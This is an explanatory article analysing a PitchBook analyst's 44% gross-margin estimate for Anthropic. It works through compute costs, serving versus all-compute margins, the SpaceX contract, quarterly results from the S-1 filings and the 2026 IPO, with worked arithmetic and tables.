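# PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's gross margin and the company's long-term commitments

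## What did PitchBook say about Anthropic's margin?

Anthropic is an American artificial-intelligence company that develops and sells the Claude models. In early September 2026, as the company prepared for its initial public offering, Harrison Rolfes, a senior analyst at the research firm PitchBook, estimated its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering what a company sells) at about 44%. He said Anthropic needed to raise it to roughly 70% to survive its commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. He said these contracts run to 2030–32.

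Both claims come from *How Anthropic makes money*, the first half of a two-part interview by Tom Lauricella of the investment-research company Morningstar. Rolfes offered the 44% as an estimate, "accounting for anything and everything I could piece together", and mentioned a note he had already written on the subject. He thought the figure was realistic, but too low to compete with companies that sell software by subscription and not very attractive to stock-market investors. He was less precise about the other figure, saying "like 70%" and giving no calculation. He did not say how large the commitments were, though *Anthropic's IPO to Cast Long Shadow Over Private AI Stocks* (Davis, 2026) reported that by November he was counting at least $855 billion.

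The interviewer, Lauricella, then pointed out that Microsoft and the business-software company ServiceNow have gross margins of around 70%. Rolfes did not build on the comparison. He answered that an AI company has to spend exorbitant amounts on compute, failed training runs and staff to keep improving its models. So the 70% margin in this exchange is a claim about costs, and the resemblance to software companies is Lauricella's interpretation.

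In the second half of the interview, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes also made the rise in gross margin from 44% to 70% one of the conditions for justifying a share sale that would value Anthropic at a reported $2 trillion, about 31 times its annualised July revenue. This is a different test from survival, because a company can pay all its bills and still be worth less than its shareholders paid for it. Three months earlier, in *Anthropic*, a PitchBook note of 9 June, Rolfes (2026) had required a gross margin of only 40% to 50%, and at least $345 billion of revenue in 2030, to support the $965 billion at which investors then valued the company.

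PitchBook sells data and research on private companies. Morningstar owns it, so the interviewer and the analyst worked for the same group. PitchBook (2025) also announced that its subscribers could use its data inside Claude, as Morningstar's customers already could. This commercial tie to Anthropic probably had little bearing on the 44% figure, which rests on compute costs that the press had already reported.

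### What Anthropic sells

Khan (2026), in *Chasing New Frontiers*, describes how Anthropic builds large language models, sells access to them, and uses the money to help pay for the next models. Developers connect their own software to Claude through the Claude Platform. Programmers use Claude Code, and people doing office work or chatting use Claude Cowork and Claude.ai. Some customers pay for what they use, and others pay a flat subscription. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributes most of the third quarter's revenue to usage-based payments.

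Providers measure usage in tokens, pieces of text of roughly three to four characters. They charge separately for input tokens (the request and any accompanying material) and output tokens (the model's answer). At the time of the interview, Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Rolfes converted the output price to about 0.0033 cents per generated word. Since $25 per million is 0.0025 cents per token, he must have assumed about 1.3 tokens per word.

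These amounts are small, but they add up when an AI agent, a model that works through a job in many steps, re-reads a long file at every step. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a PitchBook note of 20 July, Rolfes (2026) assumed that one attempt at a representative business task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. At the prices above, the input costs 30 cents and the output another 30. The customer pays the 60 cents whether or not the attempt succeeds.

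### Gross margin and the treatment of training

If a company takes in one dollar and spends 30 cents delivering what the customer bought, its gross profit is 70 cents and its gross margin is 70%. That 70 cents still has to cover research, marketing, administration, interest and tax, so a company with a high gross margin can still lose money.

A software company's direct costs are mostly the data centres that run the product and the staff who support its users. Accountants normally count the cost of writing the software as research and development, which is not subtracted when calculating gross margin. Microsoft's gross margin of roughly 70% therefore does not reflect the cost of developing its next product.

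An AI company's costs are harder to sort in this way because it uses compute, meaning rented or owned computer chips and data centres, for two purposes. Anthropic needs compute for training, which is the work of building a model, including experiments and failed runs, and for inference, which is the work of running a finished model to answer requests. Every paid request adds to the inference bill, so inference for customers belongs among the direct costs. The cost of training does not grow with the number of requests, and an analyst has to decide where to put it.

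The decision changes the result a lot. Hawthorne (2026), in *Where Anthropic’s Revenue Goes, and Why It Matters*, used Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 and found $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure spending against $16.3 billion of revenue. Of that spending, $2.4 billion generated revenue, and the other $6.5 billion went on training runs, research experiments and people who use Claude for free. For each dollar of revenue, about 15 cents went on serving paying customers and 40 cents on training, research and free use, with 45 cents left after these costs (this per-dollar calculation is not Hawthorne's).

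Subtracting only the 15 cents for customer inference from each dollar of revenue gives the serving margin, which is 85%. The margin after all compute is 45%, because the full 55 cents is subtracted. Both margins are for the same company and period and come from the same accounts. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo also drew an 85% margin from Anthropic's filing in October.

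Rolfes calculated his 44% margin by subtracting Anthropic's whole projected compute bill, including training, from revenue. This makes the comparison with Microsoft uneven, because Microsoft's margin excludes the cost of developing its next product, while Rolfes's figure for Anthropic includes the cost of building its next model. His estimate covered only the second quarter, so the 45% for the half-year does not yet test it.

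In the July note, Rolfes estimated that a frontier model priced at $25 per million output tokens earns a gross margin of about 70% on the cost of running it. That figure covers the sale of one model's output at list price and excludes training. It is separate from the 70% that he said in September the whole company must reach.

There is a reasonable case for leaving training costs out of gross margin. Once a model exists, serving another customer adds only inference costs, and investors will want to know whether each sale makes money. Hawthorne also explains that Anthropic books training costs before the resulting model earns anything, but books inference costs at the same time as the revenue that covers them. If a fast-growing company counts training as a direct cost, it subtracts the cost of larger future models from the income of its current ones, which makes current sales look less profitable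 than they are.

However, Anthropic can hardly stop training. It releases new models about twice a year, according to Davis, and its customers can try a rival's model and use Claude less without ending their contracts. If Anthropic stopped training, its serving margin might look excellent for a few months, until customers began to leave. In that sense, training is a running cost, however the accounts classify it.

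Both measures are valid, but the margin after all compute is more relevant to Rolfes's second claim, about surviving the commitments. Anthropic has to pay for the capacity it has contracted whether it uses that capacity to train models or to serve customers.

### Revenue and run-rate revenue

Calculating a margin also means dividing by a revenue figure, and two kinds were in use. Ordinary revenue is what a company earned over a stated period. Run-rate revenue scales recent sales, often from a single month, up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed person in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Rolfes divided that by twelve in the interview, which gives about $5.4 billion a month. His previous figure, $47 billion, came to $3.9 billion a month.

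The $65 billion was the July run rate, and Anthropic had not earned that much in any year. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.95 billion in the third quarter, or about $33 billion in nine months, which is half the run rate. The run rate was higher because sales were growing so fast that the latest month was far above the average. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reported from a later filing that the run rate had reached $81 billion by November.

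In the interview, Rolfes called the run rate a forward-looking projection and said it was unclear whether Anthropic would meet it. It is safer to calculate gross margin from costs and revenue for the same period, because comparing a quarter's compute bill with the run rate at the end of that quarter would make a growing company's margin look too high.

### What was public when Rolfes spoke

Rolfes said he had information on revenue and prices but very little on costs. Second-quarter revenue had passed $11.5 billion. Anthropic had earned $4.73 billion in the quarter before that, and only $787 million in the second quarter of 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in mid-August, in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, that Anthropic had given its investors the second-quarter figure and told them that adjusted operating income was positive. The word "adjusted" deserves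 some suspicion, because Rolfes had warned in June that the operating profit then forecast for the quarter left out share-based pay, which he thought could cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a quarter.

He could also see Anthropic's public list prices, but not what it cost Anthropic to produce the tokens it sold. He told Lauricella that working out that cost from the bottom up would require knowing how much power the chips draw and how long a model occupies them to produce an answer, then spreading the total across everyone who uses the model.

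Audited earnings, cash flow and customer concentration (the share of revenue that comes from the largest customers) were also missing. According to the June note, Anthropic's gross margin "does not exist in the public record". The 44% was therefore an outsider's inference, and Rolfes presented it as one.

Even the revenue figure was uncertain. Anthropic sells some of its services through cloud companies, which keep part of what the customer pays. Rolfes gave the example of two companies that each take in $100 a month. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, gives 20% to Microsoft and keeps $80. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, he said, but does not subtract the 20% from its revenue. Two identical businesses could therefore report different revenue, and so different margins.

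Rolfes expected the S-1 to settle much of this. An S-1 is the registration statement, including accounts, that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Most of all, he wanted it to break down costs clearly enough to show how much Anthropic spends on serving Claude's users, without blending several large categories into one.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which let the SEC review the document before the public could read it. PitchBook published its note estimating a 44% gross margin on 9 June, three weeks before the end of the quarter it described, and its note on token prices on 20 July. In an interview in early September, Rolfes repeated the June estimate unchanged, although the quarter had ended more than two months earlier.

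Anthropic filed the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October. On 2 November, it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of about $17 billion and a return to an operating loss. Anthropic filed a third amendment on 17 November. The next day, the SEC declared the registration effective and Anthropic priced its shares at $83, with trading due to begin on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company itself was selling about 956 million shares, worth about $79 billion at that price before fees.

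## How was the 44% worked out?

In the note of 9 June, Rolfes wrote that Anthropic had spent $0.71 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $0.56 for the second. He treated the rest of each dollar as gross profit, which gives a projected gross margin of 44% for the second quarter.

| | First quarter (actual) | Second quarter (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.00 | $1.00 |
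| Compute | $0.71 | $0.56 |
| Left over | $0.29 | $0.44 |
| Implied gross margin | 29% | 44% |

Press reports of the same projections gave revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter and $10.9 billion for the second. Multiplying these by the two ratios gives compute bills of about $3.4 billion and $6.1 billion (these figures are not in the note). Anthropic therefore expected its compute bill to grow by about 80% while its revenue more than doubled, which accounts for the whole improvement from 29% to 44%. This does not necessarily mean that Claude became cheaper to run, because the ratio of compute costs to revenue would also fall if Anthropic raised its prices or if spending on training grew more slowly than sales.

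The margin was also sensitive to small errors in the projection. If compute had cost $440 million (7%) more than projected, on revenue of $10.9 billion, the margin would have fallen to 40%, the minimum that Rolfes required to support the $965 billion valuation. Rolfes did not make this calculation either.

### Where the two ratios came from

Rolfes cited a CNBC story of 20 May by Ashley Capoot for both ratios, but the ratios seem to have originated at the Wall Street Journal. Quartz (2026) credits the Journal with both, and they also appear in two summaries of the Journal's reporting, PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* and The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*.

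The ratios came from financial projections that Anthropic gave investors during a funding round. The Journal reviewed those projections, and PitchBook got the ratios from the press. A company that is raising money has a reason to show investors an improving ratio. The first-quarter figure described a quarter that had already ended, but the $0.56 was a forecast, which the press reported with almost six weeks of the quarter left.

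According to PYMNTS, Anthropic warned investors that it might not stay profitable for the full year, because it planned to spend more on computing infrastructure.

### Compute as the only cost

Rolfes's calculation has no line for customer support, payment processing or the share of a sale that a cloud company keeps. An accountant might count any of these as a direct cost, which would push the margin below 44%.

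The projections give a rough idea of Anthropic's other spending. The company expected an operating profit of $559 million for the quarter, or about 5 cents per dollar of revenue. If 56 cents went on compute and 5 cents was profit, the other 39 cents, about $4.2 billion in total, went on everything else except share-based pay, which the profit figure left out. Most of this was probably research salaries, marketing and administration, which are not deducted when calculating gross margin. But the projections, as the press reported them, do not show how much of the $4.2 billion was direct costs.

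Payments to cloud companies could matter most. In June, Rolfes thought Amazon and Google might account for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue. If all of this was resale of Claude, and the two companies kept 20% of it, the rate he later used in his example of Anthropic's accounting, they would take 3 to 6 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's total revenue. If Anthropic counted those payments as a direct cost, the 44% would fall to between 38% and 41%. This is only an illustration, since nobody outside the company knew the resale share or the rate at the time.

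But the compute bill includes training costs, which lowers the estimated margin. Within weeks of the interview, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reported a margin of 80% excluding training costs.

The estimate was one ratio from a press report. Rolfes told Morningstar in September that it covered everything he could piece together, which is fair only in the sense that very little else was public. His description made the estimate sound like a model built up from many costs.

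### Other PitchBook margins that look similar

The 44% isn't directly comparable with the gross margins PitchBook published for AI companies before June, because those measure something different.

*Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a note of 4 March, cited a reported gross margin for Anthropic of about 40% in 2025. Anthropic had lowered this from an internal projection of 50% after inference costs came in about 23% higher than it expected. The 40% and the 29% for the first quarter of 2026 were probably measured differently, so the gap between them may not show a real fall in margin. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) noted that in early 2025 Anthropic took in only about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. Given that early shortfall, a 40% margin for the whole year almost certainly left out training costs.

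The comparison with OpenAI has a similar problem. A week before the Anthropic note, Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, gave OpenAI a gross margin of 33%, again explaining that the rest of its revenue, 67 cents of every dollar, went to compute. But for OpenAI he seems to have started from a known 2025 margin and inferred the compute share from it. His breakdown of OpenAI's first quarter also lists $6.7 billion of "infrastructure/other opex" below the gross profit line, more than the company's revenue of $5.7 billion. That $6.7 billion probably includes OpenAI's training costs. If so, OpenAI's 33% excludes most of its training costs while Anthropic's 44% includes all of its own, and Anthropic's lead was larger than 11 points.

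### An old projection by September

In the interview, Rolfes quoted the newer revenue figure of more than $11.5 billion, which Fortune (2026) had reported in August, but the margin was still based on the outdated projection of $10.9 billion.

Suppose compute had come in at $6.1 billion, exactly as projected. Dividing that by $11.5 billion gives 53 cents per dollar, and a margin of 47%. For the margin to stay at 44%, compute would have had to overshoot the projection too, reaching about $6.4 billion. Rolfes had no newer figure for compute, so he could not tell which of these was closer. (The S-1 later showed $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure spending in that quarter, according to Lorica, which works out at about 48 cents per dollar of revenue.)

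Keeping the old number was defensible, since combining actual revenue with a projected cost would have produced a margin that was no more reliable. But he presented the old number as Anthropic's current margin rather than as a forecast from May.

### The SpaceX discount

The June note was more careful than the interview. Its main caution concerns a contract with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which competes with Anthropic through its ownership of the AI developer xAI. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. SpaceX disclosed the terms in its S-1. Willison (2026) and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) both quote the statement that capacity would be "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee", but neither gives the size of the reduction.

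Those two months make up most of the second quarter, so the 44% partly reflects a temporary price. Rolfes pointed out that Anthropic's first profitable quarter came just when this computing was discounted and the company needed a good story for its S-1. He argued that even if the discount explained half of the 15-cent improvement, the other half came from fuller use of the chips and more efficient inference, and that those gains would last whatever the price of computing.

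He did not work out how that would affect the margin. Half of 15 cents is 7.5 cents, or about $0.8 billion on revenue of $10.9 billion. The full fee for May and June would have been $2.5 billion, so the discount would have been about a third, which is not unreasonable. Without the discount, under his hypothetical, compute would have cost 63.5 cents per dollar of revenue and the margin would have been 36.5%, below the 40% he thought the valuation needed.

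I would not lean on that number too heavily, however, because the "discount" may not have been a bargain.

SpaceX charged the lower fee while the capacity was still coming online, so Anthropic may have paid less because it was getting less. If so, its second-quarter computing was not unusually cheap, and the higher fee from July would bring more capacity. The effect on the margin would then depend on how quickly Anthropic could turn the extra capacity into sales.

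Rolfes wrote in June that the third quarter would be the real test. From July, the SpaceX contract alone would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, about 61% of the total compute bill projected for the second quarter. He would regard the improvement as structural if compute kept falling as a share of revenue at that price, but if the share rose, the second quarter "was a timing artifact". On 13 July, Rolfes (2026) wrote in a note titled *OpenAI* that Anthropic's expected profit "rides a ramp discount", but he didn't mention the discount when he gave the 44% in September, two months after the full fee was due to begin. Compute rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

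### Margins by type of customer

Rolfes also cautioned that 44% is an average over customers who cost very different amounts to serve. He guessed that Anthropic might earn a gross margin of 15% to 25% on businesses whose software sends Claude large numbers of requests through an application programming interface (API), and more than 60% on light consumer subscribers. He gave no calculation for either guess, but a high margin on light subscribers at least makes sense, because they pay the same flat monthly fee as heavy users and cost much less to serve.

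The average margin depends on the mix of customers. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic earns a 20% gross margin on heavy API use and 60% on light subscriptions, and has no other customers. If $40 of every $100 in revenue comes from API customers and $60 from subscribers, the gross profit is $8 plus $36, or $44, which is a margin of 44%.

Now suppose the API customers spend another $50 and nothing else changes. Gross profit rises by $10 to $54, but revenue rises to $150, so the margin drops to 36% even though no customer has become less profitable. A falling margin can therefore be a sign of growing sales to large customers, though it still leaves less of each dollar of revenue to cover other expenses.

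The guesses are hard to reconcile with the 44%, though. Rolfes put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If they were all heavy API users on whom Anthropic earned a 20% margin, and it earned 60% on the remaining revenue, its overall margin would be 28%. To reach 44%, it would have to earn an average of 40% on business customers, well above his range for heavy API use. Many of them could be lighter users or pay for subscriptions, but he did not say how many.

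It is also unclear which costs the guesses include. Rolfes attributed the gap between the two groups to inference costs, but the 44% he was breaking down also includes training costs. In July, he based his 70% margin at list price on a serving cost of $6 to $8 per million output tokens. Heavy API customers buy the same tokens, so at a cost of $7, a 20% margin would mean a price of $8.75, which is 65% below the list price of $25. Discounts that deep seem unlikely across a whole class of customers, so the June range either includes a share of training costs or was too low.

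## Did Anthropic's accounts bear the estimate out?

Rolfes's estimate of 44% was 8 points too low for the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's margin after all compute was 52%, according to its filed figures. The margin then fell to 42% in the third quarter. Over the first nine months of the year it was 43%, close to Rolfes's estimate.

The table below repeats his calculation with the filed figures, subtracting compute and infrastructure expense (the line for computing costs in Anthropic's accounts) from revenue. Anthropic calls the ratio of revenue to that expense "compute efficiency."

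| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Compute efficiency | Margin after all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.731bn | about $3.39bn | 1.40 | 28% |
| Second quarter | $11.555bn | about $5.56bn | 2.08 | 52% |
| Third quarter | $16.956bn | $9.863bn | 1.72 | 42% |
| Nine months | $33.242bn | $18.808bn | 1.77 | 43% |

Sacra, a private-company research firm, gives the revenue figures, the third-quarter and nine-month expenses, and the ratios of 2.08 and 1.72. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the expense for the first half. Dividing second-quarter revenue by 2.08 gives an expense of $5.56 billion for that quarter, which leaves $3.39 billion of the $8.945 billion for the first quarter. The margins and the other two ratios are also calculated from these figures, not reported by Anthropic.

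The inputs are consistent. The first-half and third-quarter expenses add up to the nine-month total, and dividing third-quarter revenue by expense gives 1.72. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, also puts second-quarter compute at $5.6 billion. Because Anthropic rounds its ratio to two decimal places, the margins for the first two quarters could be off by at most about 0.3 points.

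For the first quarter, the press had reported compute costs of 71 cents per dollar of revenue, and the filed figures give 72 cents. The ratios Rolfes took from the press therefore almost certainly measured the same costs as this line in the accounts. If so, his estimate for the second quarter was wrong because the forecast was wrong, not because he measured different costs.

Neither 52% nor 42% can be taken as a gross margin in the usual accounting sense. Sacra warns that the efficiency ratio does not establish one, because the expense includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests. The 2026 figures are also unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

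### The ratio for late 2025

Tully gives two conflicting figures for Anthropic's compute efficiency in the last quarter of 2025. He writes that the company collected 67 cents in sales for every dollar of infrastructure costs, then gives the ratio as 0.69.

The ratio of 0.69 fits better than 0.67. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025, of which $2.545 billion came in the first nine months, leaving $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. It spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure that year, according to TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026), and $4.381 billion of that in the first nine months, leaving about $2.9 billion for the fourth quarter. The ratio of revenue to this spending in the fourth quarter was therefore about 0.70. Because the $7.3 billion is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.71, but not 0.67. TradeIdea is a blog and not a strong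 source, so 0.69 is likely but not proven.

The 67-cent figure may come from the previous quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.382 billion and compute costs of about $2.05 billion, or about 67.5 cents of revenue for each dollar of compute costs.

A ratio of 0.69 means Anthropic was spending $1.45 on compute for every dollar of revenue at the end of 2025, a margin of minus 45%. The margin rose by more than 70 points in the following quarter, far more than it rose from the first quarter to the second, which was the improvement Rolfes was trying to explain.

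### Why the second quarter beat the projection

Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $0.66 billion above the $10.9 billion it had projected, and its compute bill was about $0.55 billion below projection. The extra revenue alone would have raised the margin by about 3 points, and the smaller compute bill added almost 5 more.

Revenue was higher because sales were growing faster than Anthropic expected. The lower compute bill is harder to explain. The reduced fee that SpaceX charged in May and June probably doesn't account for it, because Anthropic had already signed that contract when the press reported the projection and would likely have included the fee in its forecast. Anthropic may have got more work out of its chips than it expected. New capacity may also have come online later than planned, which would have postponed some of the cost rather than eliminated it.

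When Rolfes repeated the 44% in September, then, he was unknowingly understating the margin of the latest completed quarter.

### Why the margin fell in the third quarter

Revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, while compute costs rose by 78%. Each additional dollar of revenue over that period came with 80 cents of additional compute costs, up from about 32 cents between the first and second quarters.

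Anthropic's main explanation is that it had to rent computers at short notice. It bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half of the quarter's total, under short-term commitments. In the amended filing, which Dina quotes, Anthropic wrote that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

The press reports do not say how much more, but it is possible to work out how large the difference would have to be. At the second quarter's rate of 48 cents per dollar of revenue, third-quarter compute would have cost $8.15 billion. The real bill was $1.7 billion higher. For the short-term capacity to explain the whole gap, Anthropic would have had to pay $5.0 billion for something that cost $3.3 billion under a long contract, a premium of about 50%. A premium of 25% would explain about 6 of the 10 points by which the margin fell. (Both calculations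 assume that Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, which may not be true.)

Price cuts and contractual discounts also lowered the margin. According to Nolan, they reduced revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 2 points of margin if usage would have been the same without them.

TechCrunch, whose analysis Dina reports, linked the weaker margin to deals with smaller cloud providers such as Britain's Nscale, but the size of the bill suggests that SpaceX was involved too. If the $3.75 billion a quarter due to SpaceX from July came on top of the $5.0 billion, only $1.1 billion would be left for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and every other supplier. Anthropic had spent three times that in the first quarter, before it rented anything from SpaceX.

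So the $5.0 billion probably includes at least part of the SpaceX fee. Rolfes noted in June that either side can end the three-year contract with 90 days' notice, which could be why Anthropic would class it as short-term. Alternatively, SpaceX's capacity may have arrived late, and Anthropic may have paid less than the full fee.

Anthropic says it can replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as new data centres dedicated to its use come online. TechCrunch accepted this and thought the fall in margin was probably temporary. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that Anthropic will plan its needs better than it did this year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter with $433 million in all of 2023. A company growing that fast may often reserve too little compute and have to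 buy the rest at whatever price is on offer.

### Did the improvement survive the third quarter?

Under the test Rolfes set in June, the improvement was structural only if compute costs kept falling as a share of revenue in the third quarter. They rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue to 58, so, read strictly, the improvement failed the test. But a pass-or-fail test doesn't fit the result very well, because the margin lost only 10 of the roughly 24 points it had gained between the first and second quarters. Anthropic kept more than half of the gain in a quarter when it was due to pay SpaceX in full and also cut its prices.

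The size of the reversal also depends on whether the starting point is the projected or the actual second-quarter figure. Rolfes was working with a projected 56 cents, and the third quarter's 58 cents is only slightly worse than that. The reversal is large because the second quarter turned out much better than he had expected.

He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the SpaceX discount explained half of the projected improvement, which would have put the margin without it at about 36.5%. The third quarter's 42% suggests this was too pessimistic, at least for that quarter.

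The same note listed results that would change PitchBook's view of the shares. A gross margin above 45% would have counted strongly in Anthropic's favour, and one below 35% would have counted against it. The margin was above 45% in the second quarter, but between 35% and 45% in the third quarter and on average over the nine months. Anthropic met two of the other favourable conditions: it made an operating profit under standard accounting rules in at least one quarter, and its run-rate revenue was above $65 billion when it priced its shares.

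The third-quarter margin was also above the 40% that Rolfes thought Anthropic needed to justify a valuation of $965 billion, but not by much. Another $311 million of compute, about 3% of the quarter's bill, would have brought it down to 40%.

### Operating profit and loss

Operating income is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including compute, staff, marketing and administration. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

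| 2026 | Operating result | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −$1.67bn | about −$0.6bn | about −12% |
| Second quarter | +$0.97bn | about +$2.2bn | 19% |
| Third quarter | −$0.57bn | about +$2.5bn | 15% |

The adjusted results leave out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. For the second and third quarters, the adjusted dollar amounts are the margins Anthropic reported multiplied by revenue. The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures. The first-half totals were an operating loss of $693 million and, in Tully's account, adjusted income of $1.62 billion.

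Anthropic's second quarter was better than Rolfes feared when he warned about share-based pay. The company made a profit of almost $1 billion after deducting that pay. Before the deduction, its profit was about four times the projected $559 million.

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Rijo's headline mentions only the compute. But the donation charges were larger than the $1.54 billion swing from profit to loss. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, more than in the second.

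Revenue minus compute costs rose from about $6.0 billion to $7.1 billion, because revenue grew enough to outweigh the smaller share Anthropic kept of each dollar. The fall in margin and the operating loss happened in the same quarter but had largely separate causes.

Staff costs fell from $1.857 billion to $1.711 billion, so they did not cause the loss. Dina attributes the fall to some option awards becoming fully vested, which means Anthropic had finished recording their cost. The third-quarter total included $1.1 billion of share-based pay. Adding that and the $2.0 billion for donations back to the operating loss gives a profit of $2.5 billion, which matches the adjusted margin of 15%.

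Third-quarter expenses other than compute, staff and donations were $3.9 billion, or 23 cents per dollar of revenue. If any of that counts as a direct cost, the gross margin including training costs would be below 42%.

### Why the net losses are so large

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue. Almost none of this loss came from the cost of running Claude, since the operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion.

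Most of the net loss, $94.3 billion, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 and can convert the loan into shares that are later worth $300. If the borrower carries the note at its current value, it records the $200 increase as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's loss is large because its shares became so much more valuable.

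Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the same point about the first-half loss of about $80 billion and adds that the notes had in effect already been converted. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months in which it recorded a $104 billion loss. The net loss therefore doesn't indicate whether the margin was high or low.

### The share sale and the fourth quarter

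Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares, including about 24 million from existing shareholders, at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The final price of $83 was above that range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

The shares opened at $111.50 on the Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering. At $83 a share, that is about 980 million shares, considerably more than Anthropic had proposed selling in the amendment.

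By 3 December the share price was about $120, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). If $83 corresponds to $1.5 trillion, that implies a value of almost $2.2 trillion. Rolfes had wanted a 70% margin for a value of $2 trillion. Investors were therefore paying more than that after a quarter in which the margin had fallen to 42%.

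The fourth quarter ends on December 31, so Anthropic had published no results for it by early December. Sacra estimates that run-rate revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, or about $6.7 billion a month. If sales stayed at that level, revenue for the quarter would be about $20 billion. For the margin to return to 52%, compute could cost at most $9.6 billion, slightly less than Anthropic spent on it in the third quarter. Compute costs of $11.6 billion would leave the margin at 42%.

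## How much of the compute bill is a cost of serving customers?

By Hawthorne's figures, serving customers accounted for about 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, or $2.4 billion of $8.9 billion. Rolfes's method subtracts the whole bill from revenue, so the resulting 44% is not a gross margin in the usual sense, although PitchBook (2026) described it as a gross margin implied by compute data.

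The label may have distorted PitchBook's valuation. In its June note, PitchBook treated the 44% as confirmation that Anthropic's margin was high enough to support a $965 billion valuation. If its model then subtracted research costs, including training, from gross profit, it counted training costs twice, and Anthropic's margin exceeded the 40% minimum by much more than the note suggests.

### What the compute line contains

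Anthropic's compute and infrastructure line groups costs by what the company bought, whereas conventional accounts group them by purpose. Sacra's summary of the accounts does not give a cost of revenue, the total of direct costs normally used to calculate gross margin, so Hawthorne's split has to be used instead.

Anthropic's compute bill is probably almost all rent. Its capital spending in the first half was only $482 million, according to Tully, so little of the bill can have come from equipment it owned. That will change, because the company has started to buy the chips for some data centres that others operate. The accounts will spread the cost of those chips over several years.

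Splitting the compute bill between customers and training also involves some judgement, because the same chips can answer requests during the day and train a model at night. A company also has to keep spare capacity for busy hours, and charging the time it sits idle to research instead of to customers would make the serving margin look better without saving any money.

### Calculating the serving margin

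The serving margin depends on the share of compute that customers use, the size of the compute bill relative to revenue, and any other direct costs.

Serving margin = 1 − (customer share of compute × compute ÷ revenue) − other direct costs ÷ revenue

In the second quarter, compute cost $5.56 billion and revenue was $11.555 billion, so compute took 48 cents of each dollar. The table applies the formula to several possible customer shares. The last column also subtracts 10 cents per dollar for other direct costs, which is roughly what payments to cloud resellers might come to. (These are illustrations, not figures that Anthropic reports.)

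| Customer share of compute | Serving cost per dollar of revenue | Serving margin | With 10 cents of other direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 13 cents | 87% | 77% |
| 40% | 19 cents | 81% | 71% |
| 50% | 24 cents | 76% | 66% |
| 60% | 29 cents | 71% | 61% |
| 75% | 36 cents | 64% | 54% |
| 100% | 48 cents | 52% | 42% |

The first row assumes that the half-year share of 27% also held in the second quarter. Even if customers had used twice that share, the serving margin would have been about 74% before other direct costs.

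The share of compute used by customers also affects the margin after all compute, which was 45% in the first half. If customers had used half of the compute and serving them had still cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the full compute bill would have been 30 cents per dollar and the margin would have been 70%.

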